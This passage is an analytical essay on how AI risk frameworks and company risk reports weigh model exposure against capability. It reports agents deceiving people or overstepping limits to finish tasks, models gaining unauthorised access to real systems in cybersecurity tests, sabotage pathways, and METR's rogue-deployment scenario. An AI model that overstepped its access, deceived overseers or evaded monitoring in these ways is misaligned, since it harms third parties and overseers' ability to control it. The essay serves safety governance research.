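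A capability threshold can therefore include an assumption about exposure. Estimating the additional harm requires assuming how many people would try to misuse the model and what they could obtain. Suppose one user in ten million wants to build a biological weapon. A model with 20 million users would have about two such people, and a model with a billion would have about 100. A threshold set for the smaller number and never revised would be too lenient for the larger one. A company can avoid this by assuming from the start that the most dangerous people will get access. That assumption is sensible for a model that anyone can download but may be too strict for one that only a few vetted laboratories can use.

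Companies also limit exposure to reduce risk. The METR comparison includes limits on access among deployment safeguards, and the EU Code gives the example of releasing a model to vetted users first and then to more people as evidence accumulates. A company could do this without estimating how much risk each expansion adds.

Anthropic's policy has moved furthest from relying on capability thresholds alone. Until early 2026, the company had to adopt specified safeguards when a model crossed a threshold, such as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training create and use weapons capable of mass casualties. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that such decisions were becoming harder and more subjective. It published a separate report on the risk that the model would sabotage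 people's work.

Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy. Version 3.0 introduced Risk Reports, which are supposed to quantify risk across all of the company's deployed models. The policy still has capability thresholds, and Anthropic has since revised the ones for AI research and for chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026 and, according to its contents page, has detailed rules for the reports, including their scope, timing and external review.

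An overall judgement of risk can take account of facts that a threshold leaves out. For example, a company's ten models may each fall just below a threshold but together reach hundreds of millions of people. But an overall judgement also gives the company more discretion, because it is harder for outsiders to dispute a conclusion that rests on dozens of estimates, some of them confidential, than to dispute whether a model passed a specific test.

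*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. It also raises the concern that other companies could use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments. Anthropic has since allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. This may help, but a promise to quantify risk doesn't require a report to count users, permissions or anything else about exposure.

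| Framework | Main basis for decisions | Where exposure enters |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Capability tiers, to which developers may add other measures | Developers must consider it, but can describe it in words |
| OpenAI, version 2 | High and Critical capability thresholds | Deployment sets the deadline for safeguards at the High threshold |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Critical Capability Levels | In the harm scenarios behind each level |
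| Anthropic, since version 3.0 | Capability thresholds and Risk Reports | In the reports' coverage of all deployed models |

### Internal use

A developer's own use of a model can be dangerous before the model has any customers. All three companies track whether models can automate AI research, an ability that a developer could use without releasing the model. The number of business users, one of the measures in Annex XIII, would then be zero. The important facts would be how many copies were running, what code they could change and who checked their work.

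OpenAI's Critical threshold requires safeguards during development. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the 2025 version for including the risk that a misaligned model causes harm during internal use, which the previous version had barely addressed. But it calls the proposed safeguards inadequate and points out that the framework doesn't specify how confident OpenAI must be that they work.

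In August 2026, OpenAI reported that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during an internal cybersecurity test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), began preparing another version of its safety framework, and tightened the isolation, network access and permissions of its research systems. The last three measures reduce a model's exposure without changing the model. They limit what it can connect to during testing, which a capability threshold doesn't record.

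The EU Code covers internal use less strictly than release. It defines "use" to include the developer's own use, and it requires lighter evaluations throughout a model's life. A developer can schedule these for when more people get access to a model or when it gains new affordances. But the main deadline for a full assessment is just before the model goes on the market, so a company could use a new model on its own code for months without one, unless the lighter evaluations gave it a reason to do one sooner.

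### What ordinary risk management would add

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, compare AI developers' practices with established standards for managing risk. They conclude that the practices emerging for the most advanced models often don't match those standards and may undermine them. They sort the unsolved problems by whether researchers have not agreed on what to do, AI practice conflicts with established methods, or organisations fail to apply agreed methods.

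The standards divide the work into planning, identifying risks, analysing them, deciding whether they are acceptable, and reducing them. Planning includes defining the system's purpose, operating environment and likely users. Ziosi and colleagues also include downstream uses and wider social and economic conditions. An assessor who follows this order has to describe much of a system's exposure before analysing any particular risk. By contrast, developers can set and test a capability threshold without knowing who will use the model.

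The difference arises partly because most AI risk standards were written for narrow systems. The maker of an insulin pump knows what the pump is for, roughly who will wear it and what happens if it delivers the wrong dose. The developer of a general-purpose model can't list all its uses, as Zanotti and colleagues noted. Under Ziosi and colleagues' classification, measuring coupling across a whole economy would be a problem on which researchers lack agreement, while a developer that didn't count its business users or record its own agents' permissions would be failing to apply existing methods.

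## How published risk reports combine propensity with exposure

A developer grants its own agents' permissions and can log what they do, so it can examine them more easily than its customers' agents. Since October 2025, Anthropic has published reports that combine facts about how people use its models with evidence about how the models behave. METR did something similar for four companies in 2026. These documents come closer than any framework to multiplying a rate of harmful behaviour by the number of tasks and the harm per failure, but most of their conclusions are qualitative.

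### The 2025 pilot

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that Anthropic's models would, on their own initiative, take harmful actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. They focused on Claude Opus 4, the company's most capable model when they began writing, and judged the risk "very low, but not completely negligible".

They were moderately confident that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage without getting caught. They didn't think these points about the model were enough to make their case, so they also analysed specific pathways to harm.

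Each pathway connects a behaviour to something the model can affect. In Anthropic's later reports, for example, one pathway is inserting hidden flaws into code so that future misaligned models can exploit them. A model can do this only if people let it write important code. Another pathway is undermining decisions within a major government, which requires officials to use the model. A list of pathways is therefore partly a list of exposures, although it doesn't show how large each exposure is.

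In its full pilot report, Anthropic (2025) was strongly reassured about pathways that would require long, reliable and hidden work, but less so about those that a single action could complete. Suppose a model performs each step of a plan correctly 95% of the time. It would complete a 100-step plan only 0.6% of the time, but a one-step plan 95% of the time. Unreliability therefore gives people much less protection from a single harmful action than from a long plan. To prevent the single action, a company has to rely more on the model's propensities and on limiting what the model can access.

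*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes the pilot as a six-month analysis that gathered information from hundreds of people and identified nine pathways. Studying real deployments also revealed constraints that had not come up in hypothetical exercises. The number of people involved suggests that knowledge of the model's uses and safeguards was spread across the company.

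METR (2025) reviewed the pilot and agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was about propensity. It thought Opus 4 could in theory do a significant amount of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the evaluations would not make obvious, though it considered this unlikely.

### From one model to a whole company

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first under the company's rewritten policy. It covered Anthropic's activities as a whole, including models that only its staff could use. For each category of risk, Anthropic assessed both the marginal risk its own systems added and the absolute risk if every AI developer had similar models and practices. The second assessment matters because a practice might be tolerable at one company but dangerous if ten adopted it.

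Anthropic wrote that the likelihood of sabotage was "sensitive to model capabilities and usage patterns" and gave two examples. If models were unreliable at complex technical work and people closely reviewed everything they did, serious sabotage would be very unlikely. If models routinely did significant technical work with very little oversight, as senior employees do, serious sabotage would be "highly plausible". Capability and oversight both change between the examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much either one matters by itself.

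Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model, resembled the second example much more than a chatbot would. Anthropic's staff used it "heavily" for coding, generating data and other agent tasks. It worked on research, model training, security and the safeguards for deployed models, both with and without a human operator.

Anthropic knew less about how outsiders used the model. It believed that the general public, major governments and major technology companies, including some rival AI developers, would use it substantially. Two of the report's eight pathways, sabotage of research at other AI developers and sabotage of government decisions, depended on this use. The number of users would be a poor guide to either, because one ministry's use could matter more than everyday use by a million people.

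The report was more specific about severity. Anthropic prioritised forms of sabotage that could increase the likelihood of a transformative global catastrophe by, for example, 50% or more. This increase is proportional, so a 50% increase would raise a 2% chance to 3%. Anthropic rated the overall sabotage risk "very low but not negligible".

The February report also rated the risk from AI automating research as very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this rating. The rating could still be correct, but a weak argument gives outsiders little reason to rely on it.

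### A better-aligned model with a higher risk

In April 2026, Anthropic assessed a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) divides the problem in two. To cause harm through one of the pathways, a model must attempt a harmful action and the attempt must succeed:

chance of harm = chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds

The first factor depends mainly on propensity, and the second depends on the model's skill, its access and the company's safeguards.

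Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model it had released, yet rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It described the model as much more capable than its predecessors, and people also used it more autonomously. A model can be better aligned and still pose more risk. If the chance of an attempt halved while the chance of success tripled, the risk would rise by 50%, but an assessor who measured only propensity would report an improvement.

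Only a small set of outside customers could use Mythos Preview. Anthropic decided, without any calculation, that this limit reduced the risk from outside use enough to leave those pathways out of the assessment, which cut the number of pathways from eight to six.

Second, Anthropic considered whether limited access made any of the remaining pathways impossible. Its staff used Mythos Preview extensively as an autonomous agent, including in applications that used computing resources, but the model didn't have permission to manage access controls. Anthropic concluded that the model still had the opportunity to perform most of the actions in the pathways, and that limited access alone couldn't rule out any pathway. Anthropic therefore had to rely mostly on the model's alignment and on monitoring and security for reassurance.

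Anthropic's February report included innocent mistakes in especially high-stakes situations, but the April report excluded "honest mistakes". Leaving them out understates how much the number of tasks matters to overall harm, because rare honest mistakes happen more often as people give a model more work. The exclusion makes sense in a report about misalignment, but a "very low" rating for misalignment doesn't cover all the harm an agent might cause.

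### The August formula

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026. The 186-page report describes the situation on 15 July, and its misalignment section concentrates on Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. The blogger thezvi (2026) quotes many of the report's definitions and claims in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Anthropic defines misalignment in terms of individual computations that a model carries out in a particular context. Under this definition, a computation is misaligned if it could plausibly affect the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object to it, for example because it was unethical or illegal. The same model can therefore be misaligned in one context and not in another.

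Risk, in this section of the report, is the total catastrophic harm that Anthropic should expect from misaligned computations after its safeguards have had their effect. Anthropic first divided it into three parts:

total risk = covered risk + risk through other pathways + risk from engineered misalignment

Covered risk comes from misalignment that arises naturally and causes harm through one of eight listed pathways, which again included outside use. Engineered misalignment is misalignment that a person or an AI system creates deliberately, perhaps by tampering with training data. Anthropic then divided the covered risk again:

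covered risk = risk from known misalignment + risk from unknown pervasive misalignment + risk from unknown context-dependent misalignment

Misalignment is known if there is reason to think it exists. Pervasive misalignment occurs across a wide range of inputs, so evaluators would expect to see it in training or testing. Context-dependent misalignment occurs in circumstances narrow enough that they could plausibly miss it. The two unknown categories cover only severe misalignment. Each of the three risks is a product:

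probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of the harm that remains unmitigated

Here is how the calculation would work with invented numbers:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Fraction unmitigated | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% | 5 | 10% | 0.5 |
| Unknown, pervasive | 1% | 1,000 | 40% | 4 |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 10% | 100 | 10% | 1 |
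| Total | | | | 5.5 |

In this example, pervasive misalignment is the least likely kind of misalignment but contributes most of the risk, because it would do the most harm and be the hardest to mitigate. Showing that it is very unlikely is therefore not enough to show that it contributes little risk.

Anthropic's own assessments were verbal:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Mitigation |
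|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Already observed | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely | No separate rating | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Expected harm rated low, with less confidence | (included in the previous column) | Likely |

thezvi calls the formula an "accounting identity", meaning that it is true by definition and helps only if someone can estimate its terms. That is fair, but the formula does make gaps easier to find. For example, it shows that a reader needs to know how much harm pervasive misalignment would do.

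Verbal ratings are also difficult to multiply. Suppose "low" means anywhere from 1% to 10%. The product of two low fractions could then be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%, a hundredfold range. With three low fractions, the range would be a thousandfold. Two assessors could therefore agree on every rating and still have very different overall estimates in mind.

### Where exposure enters the formula

None of the three factors measures the number of tasks, users or permissions. Exposure mainly affects the expected harm. An assessor could estimate this from the number of tasks, the rate of harmful attempts and the average harm per attempt, as for separate settings of use.

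Suppose a model has a 1% chance of having a context-dependent misalignment that would lead to a harmful attempt in one task per million. If the misalignment exists, the company should expect ten attempts over ten million tasks and 100 over 100 million. The probability that it exists is 1% in both cases, but the expected harm is ten times higher in the second. A rating of "low" is therefore easier to interpret if it comes with the number of tasks it assumes.

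More use can also help a company notice a problem. Anthropic argues that, for most reversible harms from internal use, a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, many of them where the company monitors its models. It concludes that it would probably detect at least one attempt and could then respond before the harm became catastrophic.

If the company had a 30% chance of detecting each attempt independently, it would have a 97% chance of detecting at least one out of ten. If it stopped the model after the first detection, it would miss an average of about 2.3 attempts before then. Increasing the number of tasks from ten million to 100 million would then add very little harm, because the company would stop the model long before it had finished them.

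This result depends on a quick response and reversible harm. If a single undetected attempt could do permanent damage, 2.3 would be far too many, so Anthropic made a separate argument for irreversible threats. The result also depends on attempts being independent, which they wouldn't be if misalignment spread between copies of a model during deployment.

For outside use, Anthropic argued instead that the risk was lower because customers probably used the covered models less than its own staff did, and in more conservative ways. This is plausible for Model 2, which had no outside users. But volume matters less for the pathways through governments and other AI developers, where a few tasks could influence important decisions. Checking the claim would require separate figures for inside and outside use and an explanation of "conservative", which might mean that customers give agents fewer permissions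 or check their work more often.

Anthropic also managed Model 2's exposure by staging its internal release. According to thezvi, the company reviewed the model before wide internal use and first deployed it on a limited basis where controls were better.

### Why the rating rose

The August report raised the rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". In a later document about Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explained that the new rating reflected greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 and Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agent tasks and generating data, but Anthropic didn't attribute the new rating to heavier use.

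Anthropic made some of those disclosures itself. It searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access, and found three incidents where a model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real systems. It later found a fourth in a separate set of transcripts.

These incidents show how exposure changes the harm a model can cause. A model that breaks into a simulated network during a test harms nobody, but if it can also connect to the internet, similar behaviour can affect a real organisation that has no part in the test. Here the evaluators' own work created the exposure before any customer was involved.

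The search also provides a denominator, which incident reports usually lack. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of about one in 47,000. This rate applies only to cybersecurity tests, in which the model's task involves hacking, so it would be wrong to multiply it by the number of ordinary conversations with Claude. Even for these tests, the rate is uncertain because it is based on only three incidents.

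Anthropic wrote that its arguments would probably still support a rating of "very low", but that it chose "low" because it was less certain. thezvi disagreed and was inclined to call the risk "medium", though he noted that the labels have no strict definitions. He also pointed out that Anthropic had separately rated the risk from engineered misalignment as "low". That risk is part of the total, so the total must be at least "low".

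The change of rating could therefore mean that the probability of catastrophe had doubled or risen tenfold, or that Anthropic's best estimate was unchanged but the range of plausible values had widened. Kaplan and Garrick's family of risk curves was designed to separate these possibilities, which a one-word rating combines.

### METR's assessment of four companies

An outside assessor can compare a company's account with the assessor's own tests and with what it learns from other companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast AI was progressing.

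METR examined one main scenario, a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted its evidence under three headings borrowed from criminal investigations:

| Heading | METR's question | Closest term in risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Means | What harmful actions could agents take? | Capability |
| Motive | Might agents attempt them? | Propensity |
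| Opportunity | Could attempts succeed, given the safeguards? | Affordances, especially freedom from oversight |

METR assessed means by combining the companies' information with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents were doing significant engineering work at the companies. When progress was easy to check, they could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

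To assess motive, METR collected incidents from public reports, private company disclosures and its own tests. It rated each one by how far the agent had exceeded its permitted task and how much it had tried to conceal. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no egregious actions aimed at gaining long-term power.

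METR gave little weight to propensity benchmarks and artificial demonstrations of misalignment. Incidents have the advantage of showing what agents do in actual work and difficult tests. However, to calculate an incident rate for each company, METR would also need to know how many tasks the agents performed and what share of incidents people noticed.

To assess opportunity, METR examined the companies' safeguards. It found that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring this reasoning was likely to work. It also found that real monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour.

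METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They didn't have the means to make one highly robust. For example, they couldn't hide a large deployment from an active investigation or keep it running through a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months.

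This conclusion is about whether a dangerous event could begin and continue. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, METR described a scenario and broadly judged its likelihood, but didn't measure the damage, such as how many people it would harm. Starting with the scenario and its likelihood is sensible because the damage would depend on what the rogue agents did next, which is even harder to predict.

### Why METR assessed companies and not models

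METR designed its assessment to be repeated at regular intervals. It considers this much more promising for misalignment risks than the usual practice of assessing a single model when it is publicly released.

One reason is that an assessment at public release comes too late to cover a model's earlier internal use, and it never happens for a model that the company does not release, such as Model 2.

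Another reason is that much of the exposure depends on the company rather than on any one model. Suppose a company lets its existing agents start changing the code that trains future models. Evaluating the agents' model again might give the same result, but a periodic assessment of the company could record the new access. That assessment could also consider several models that work together under the same monitoring system.

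A company assessment can become outdated quickly. METR's assessment covered the four weeks from 16 February to 16 March and appeared about two months later. Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April, before the assessment was published. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

### What the companies could withhold

The four companies didn't have the right to approve METR's public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. But each company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish, and could redact or anonymise any of it.

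METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. It acknowledged that judging importance was subjective. It had removed some interesting supporting details without marking each removal. It also tried to avoid inviting obvious comparisons between the companies.

A company could also leave without public notice at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company joined and withdrew. If companies with worse results were more likely to leave, the report would make the industry look safer than it was.

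METR also acknowledged pressure to maintain good relationships with the companies, because its work depends on them. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions. It stands by those conclusions and wants future assessments to have clearer standards for disclosure.

These limits matter more for exposure than for capability. Another evaluator can test a public model and compare the results with METR's, but nobody outside the companies can independently count their internal agents or list what those agents can access.

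### Which parts are numbers

The exposure information in the Anthropic reports is a mixture of adverbs, yes-or-no facts and a few counts:

| Quantity | How Anthropic described it | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use of Opus 4.6, Mythos 5 and Model 2 | "Heavily" | Words |
| Outside use of Opus 4.6 | "To a substantial degree" | Words |
| Outside use of Mythos Preview | A small set of customers | Words |
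| Mythos Preview's access | Could use computing resources but not manage access controls | Yes or no |
| Cybersecurity tests with possible internet access | About 141,000 transcripts | Number |
| Contractors' chats without biological-weapons filters | 133 million | Number |

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* takes its figure from the August report. The 133 million chats took place over about eleven months, an average of roughly 400,000 a day. The figure measures volume, but it doesn't show how many contractors there were or what they asked, and most of the chats may have had nothing to do with biology.

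Both counts measure use that lacked an intended protection. They are more precise than the descriptions of everyday use, perhaps because a company that discovers such a problem has to find out how far it extends. They also show that Anthropic can count this kind of exposure when it has a reason to.

A yes-or-no fact, such as whether a model can manage access controls, is useful because an auditor could check it and it helps determine which pathways are possible. "Heavily" is harder to use because the word could still apply if a company's agents went from one million tasks a month to 50 million.

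The August report measures capability much more precisely than exposure. It includes a test of whether models can find the causes of technical problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. thezvi reports scores of 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2, and Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate a model able to replace its research staff. Readers have only the word "heavily" to compare how much work Anthropic gives the two models.

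## The case for requiring exposure measurement and the objections to it

A regulator could require developers to replace words such as "heavily" with figures. The case for such a rule rests on four premises:

1. The harm to expect from a model depends on its exposure.
2. Exposure varies between deployments in ways that the model's test scores don't reveal.
3. Assessors can measure exposure well enough to change decisions.
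4. Assessors can obtain the data they need.

If all four are true, assessments that ignore exposure will lead to some avoidable mistakes. A rule requiring exposure measurement could still be a bad idea if it cost too much, or if companies used the measurements to justify unsafe releases.

### When one user is enough

Accidents clearly depend on exposure, since heavier use gives rare errors more chances to occur. It is less clear that deliberate misuse does. If one person could use a model to start an epidemic, it might not seem to matter whether the model has 20 million users or a billion.

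Suppose again that one user in ten million wants to build a biological weapon, and that each of these people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding with the model's help:

| Users | Chance that at least one wants to build a weapon | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.00001% |
| 20 million | 86% | 0.2% |
| 1 billion | Almost 100% | 9.5% |

In this example, increasing a model's users fiftyfold from 20 million greatly raises the chance that at least one attacker succeeds, because most attackers fail. It can't much raise the chance that there is a would-be attacker, since 20 million users probably already include one. The additional users would make little difference only if almost every attacker would succeed.

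Restricting the model to 1,000 vetted scientists reduces the risk far more than halving the number of public users would. Vetting should also make would-be attackers rarer than one in ten million. For biological misuse, knowing who can use a model is therefore more useful than knowing exactly how many people do.

Risk models for other kinds of misuse also include quantities that a capability score leaves out. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks using the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the probability of success and the damage per attack. In seven of its nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher when attackers used the best AI available at the time, and none of the four factors was the main cause across the scenarios. The estimates are tentative, but they suggest that AI can increase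 the quantity of attacks as well as their quality. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) scores both the expected casualties per biological incident and the cumulative expected casualties, which also depend on the number of incidents.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn against multiplying capability, autonomy and access in the same way for every danger. For example, people can do severe harm with a system that has little autonomy, so a low autonomy score shouldn't cancel out the risk of misuse. Harm depends on exposure, but an assessor has to work out which part of exposure matters for each danger.

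### Does capability already predict exposure?

A developer might object that capability scores already contain most of the information about exposure. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* predicts that people will use more capable AIs more and give them greater affordances, because this will be very productive. Its guess is that, without specific countermeasures, AIs that speed up AI research threefold would pose a misalignment risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. The figure rises to about 5% for a tenfold speed-up and 25% for AIs just capable enough to automate the research fully. But these guesses assume the affordances that such AIs would probably have, so they wouldn't apply to a copy that its developer kept disconnected from everything else.

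Even if capability predicted exposure well across generations of models, it wouldn't distinguish two deployments of the same model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes "configuration drift", in which a new tool or a looser filter changes the risk after an audit even though the model stays the same. It also describes "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a company's best-known product and misses an internal tool with broader permissions. A more capable model can also have less exposure. Anthropic's Model 2 scored higher than Mythos 5 on a research test but had no outside users.

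A more serious problem is that a capable model may gain access that nobody gave it. For example, OpenAI reported that an unreleased model accessed external systems during a test. Assessors therefore need capability tests to know when they can rely on permission records. They can treat the list of granted permissions as a minimum and use a realistic copy of the model's environment to test whether it can obtain more. If it can, they should assume broad access regardless of the list.

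### Measuring something that keeps changing

A developer has no users to count before release, but it can forecast a range. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) suggests using early indicators when nobody has estimated a model's risk yet. These include the model's training data, whether it will be open source, which other systems will integrate it and how many people might use it. They would help decide which evaluations to require. A rough forecast is enough for this, since the decision is unlikely to depend on whether a model will have 80 million users or 120 million.

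Exposure can also change a week after an assessment. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that a finding lapse automatically when one of its assumptions stops being true. For example, an auditor might conclude that a risk is acceptable as long as the model has fewer than 50 million users and no payment tools. If the developer added a payment tool, the developer would need a new review even though the model hadn't changed.

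This solution fails once a developer publishes a model's weights, because nobody can count all the copies or withdraw them. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that most biological design tools, specialised AI programs for biologists, are open source and lack guardrails. Brundage and colleagues focus on models with private weights, and say that only part of their proposal applies to other models.

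Before a developer publishes a model's weights, the assessor can still account for the lack of limits on its use by assuming that anyone might run it with any tools and without monitoring. After publication, download counts may help to estimate ordinary use, but they can't rule out access by a dangerous person. The claim that assessors can measure exposure well enough is therefore weakest for open models, where exposure may be greatest, so a decision to publish weights has to depend mainly on what the model can do.

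### False precision

Even when exposure data are available, turning them into a score can make them less informative. *CORTEX* (2025) gives each AI system a value for "environmental exposure", which is 0.80–0.90 for systems with high external reach and lower for internal tools. Even if an internal tool with 100 users scored only 0.1, a public chatbot with 100 million users would score at most nine times as much, despite having a million times as many users. The same value also covers whether people use the system in sensitive fields such as health care, so someone who saw only a score of 0.85 couldn't tell whether it reflected millions of users or use in one hospital.

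The weights in a combined score can matter as much as the evidence. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a website where users can use a slider to set how much capability contributes to a model's risk rating. Moving the slider can substantially change both the ratings and the models' ranking. The slider at least makes the choice of weight visible, whereas a company that published a single score could hide it.

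Assessors can avoid much of this problem by reporting exposure in its original units. "2,000 tasks a day, with permission to delete customer records" is more useful than "0.85" because a reader can check it and see what to change. When assessors do combine numbers, they should use ranges and check whether the decision would be the same throughout the range. If it would, even an estimate that is uncertain by a factor of ten can be good enough.

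### Privacy and commercial secrets

Ziosi and colleagues divide deployment data into data on where organisations have integrated a model, how people use the resulting applications, and what harm follows. They report that developers disclose little about integration and that companies collect application data inconsistently. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, found that the use and impact of their main models after deployment were among the topics companies disclosed least about. The average overall score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the 2025 edition added new companies and indicators, so greater secrecy may not explain the whole fall.

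The secrecy of usage data isn't a good reason to rely on model scores alone, because test results can be secret too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers know how their models performed in internal evaluations, and much of what they know about their systems remains undisclosed. An assessor who needs a developer's help to test a model could ask for usage figures at the same time.

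The privacy objection is stronger for some data than for others. A developer can report how many tasks its agents performed without revealing what any customer asked. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed more than 150 documents about 13 organisations and concluded that companies that host their own services can track how and why people use models without compromising privacy. But finding out whether a chatbot encourages emotional dependence may require someone, or another model, to read intimate conversations. A table of uses by sector and country could also identify a customer if only one ministry in a small country uses the model.

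The records that explain an agent's actions can be just as sensitive. *agent-risk* notes that the saved steps used to replay an agent's work may contain user data. It identifies conditions under which redacted logs still determine parts of the risk estimate, and an operator can check these conditions before using the logs. This lets an assessor ask for less data when that would be enough.

Companies may also fear that usage figures will help their competitors. Brundage and colleagues respond that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms. An AI auditor could read sensitive records at the company's offices under a nondisclosure agreement, or receive summaries of records that are too sensitive to share. But the public must then trust the auditor. Partnership on AI argues that private disclosure can't by itself create trust and accountability,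 and that the public still doesn't know how common most harms and serious incidents are.

Assessors can obtain much of the exposure data from developers if a law or contract gives them access. But developers don't have all of it. For example, the permissions a bank gives its AI agents may appear only in the bank's records.

### Low exposure as an excuse

Measuring exposure could make decisions worse if companies treat low exposure as permission to take risks. A developer might release a badly aligned model because only 500 people can use it, then give it to five million people a month later based on the same assessment. *agent-risk* also warns that a deployer could define a loss or set a safety margin in a way that favours approval, and recommends declaring these choices and the decision rule before anyone sees the results.

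A strict rule would require more safeguards when exposure is high but never fewer when it is low. This would prevent developers from using low exposure to excuse weak safeguards, but a company that gave a risky model to 500 vetted users would have the same duties as one that released it to everyone, and would have less reason to start small. A better rule would allow fewer safeguards for low exposure only while the developer enforces the limit on access. Before expanding access, the developer would need the safeguards required for the larger release.

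Protection against some dangers shouldn't be negotiable. Touzet and colleagues compared the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, financial and submarine industries and found that all five combine estimates of probability with firm requirements for preventing unacceptable events. AI regulators could do the same by keeping fixed capability thresholds for the worst dangers. Developers would then have to protect a model that would be catastrophic if stolen, even if its estimated exposure was low.

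### Who should measure what

Developers, deployers (organisations that use a model in their own products or work), auditors and regulators each have access to different facts:

| Who | What they are best placed to measure |
|---|---|
| Developer | Users and tasks on its own servers, and the permissions and number of its own agents |
| Deployer | The permissions it grants, how well people check the work, and how long it could manage without the model |
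| Auditor | Whether the developer's and deployer's figures are accurate and complete |
| Regulator | How many essential organisations depend on the same model or supplier |

Touzet and colleagues offer one possible framework, in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit those risk models, and regulators compare the results with limits that society has chosen in advance. This stops a developer from both estimating a risk and deciding how much of it the public should accept. However, the framework depends on developers knowing what their customers do.

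The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* recommends that deployers assess the risks of their own uses but not systemic risks. A hospital can test whether its nurses can work without a model, but it may have no way to find out that nine nearby hospitals depend on the same model. A regulator can find this out by asking all ten. The essay also recommends involving outside experts, because AI companies lack independence and some of the knowledge needed to understand harm.

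Someone also has to consider how the measurements fit together. The essay cites Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people in 2005. Attention to a broken levee led to a $14.5 billion flood control system, but weakened public services and crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. Similarly, a developer, a hospital and a cloud supplier could each reduce the risk they know about and still leave patients in danger if the hospital's backup system uses the same cloud supplier as the model.

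Auditors can sometimes check exposure without reading anyone's conversations. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine how a company allocates its computing hardware, which could reveal a large internal deployment that the company hasn't announced. If a company reported that its staff rarely used a model, but a fifth of its chips were running that model for them, the auditor would know to investigate.

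### Regulating models, uses or companies

A law also needs a trigger, the fact that determines whom it covers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, argues that the trigger for frontier AI rules should usually be a feature of the company developing the AI.

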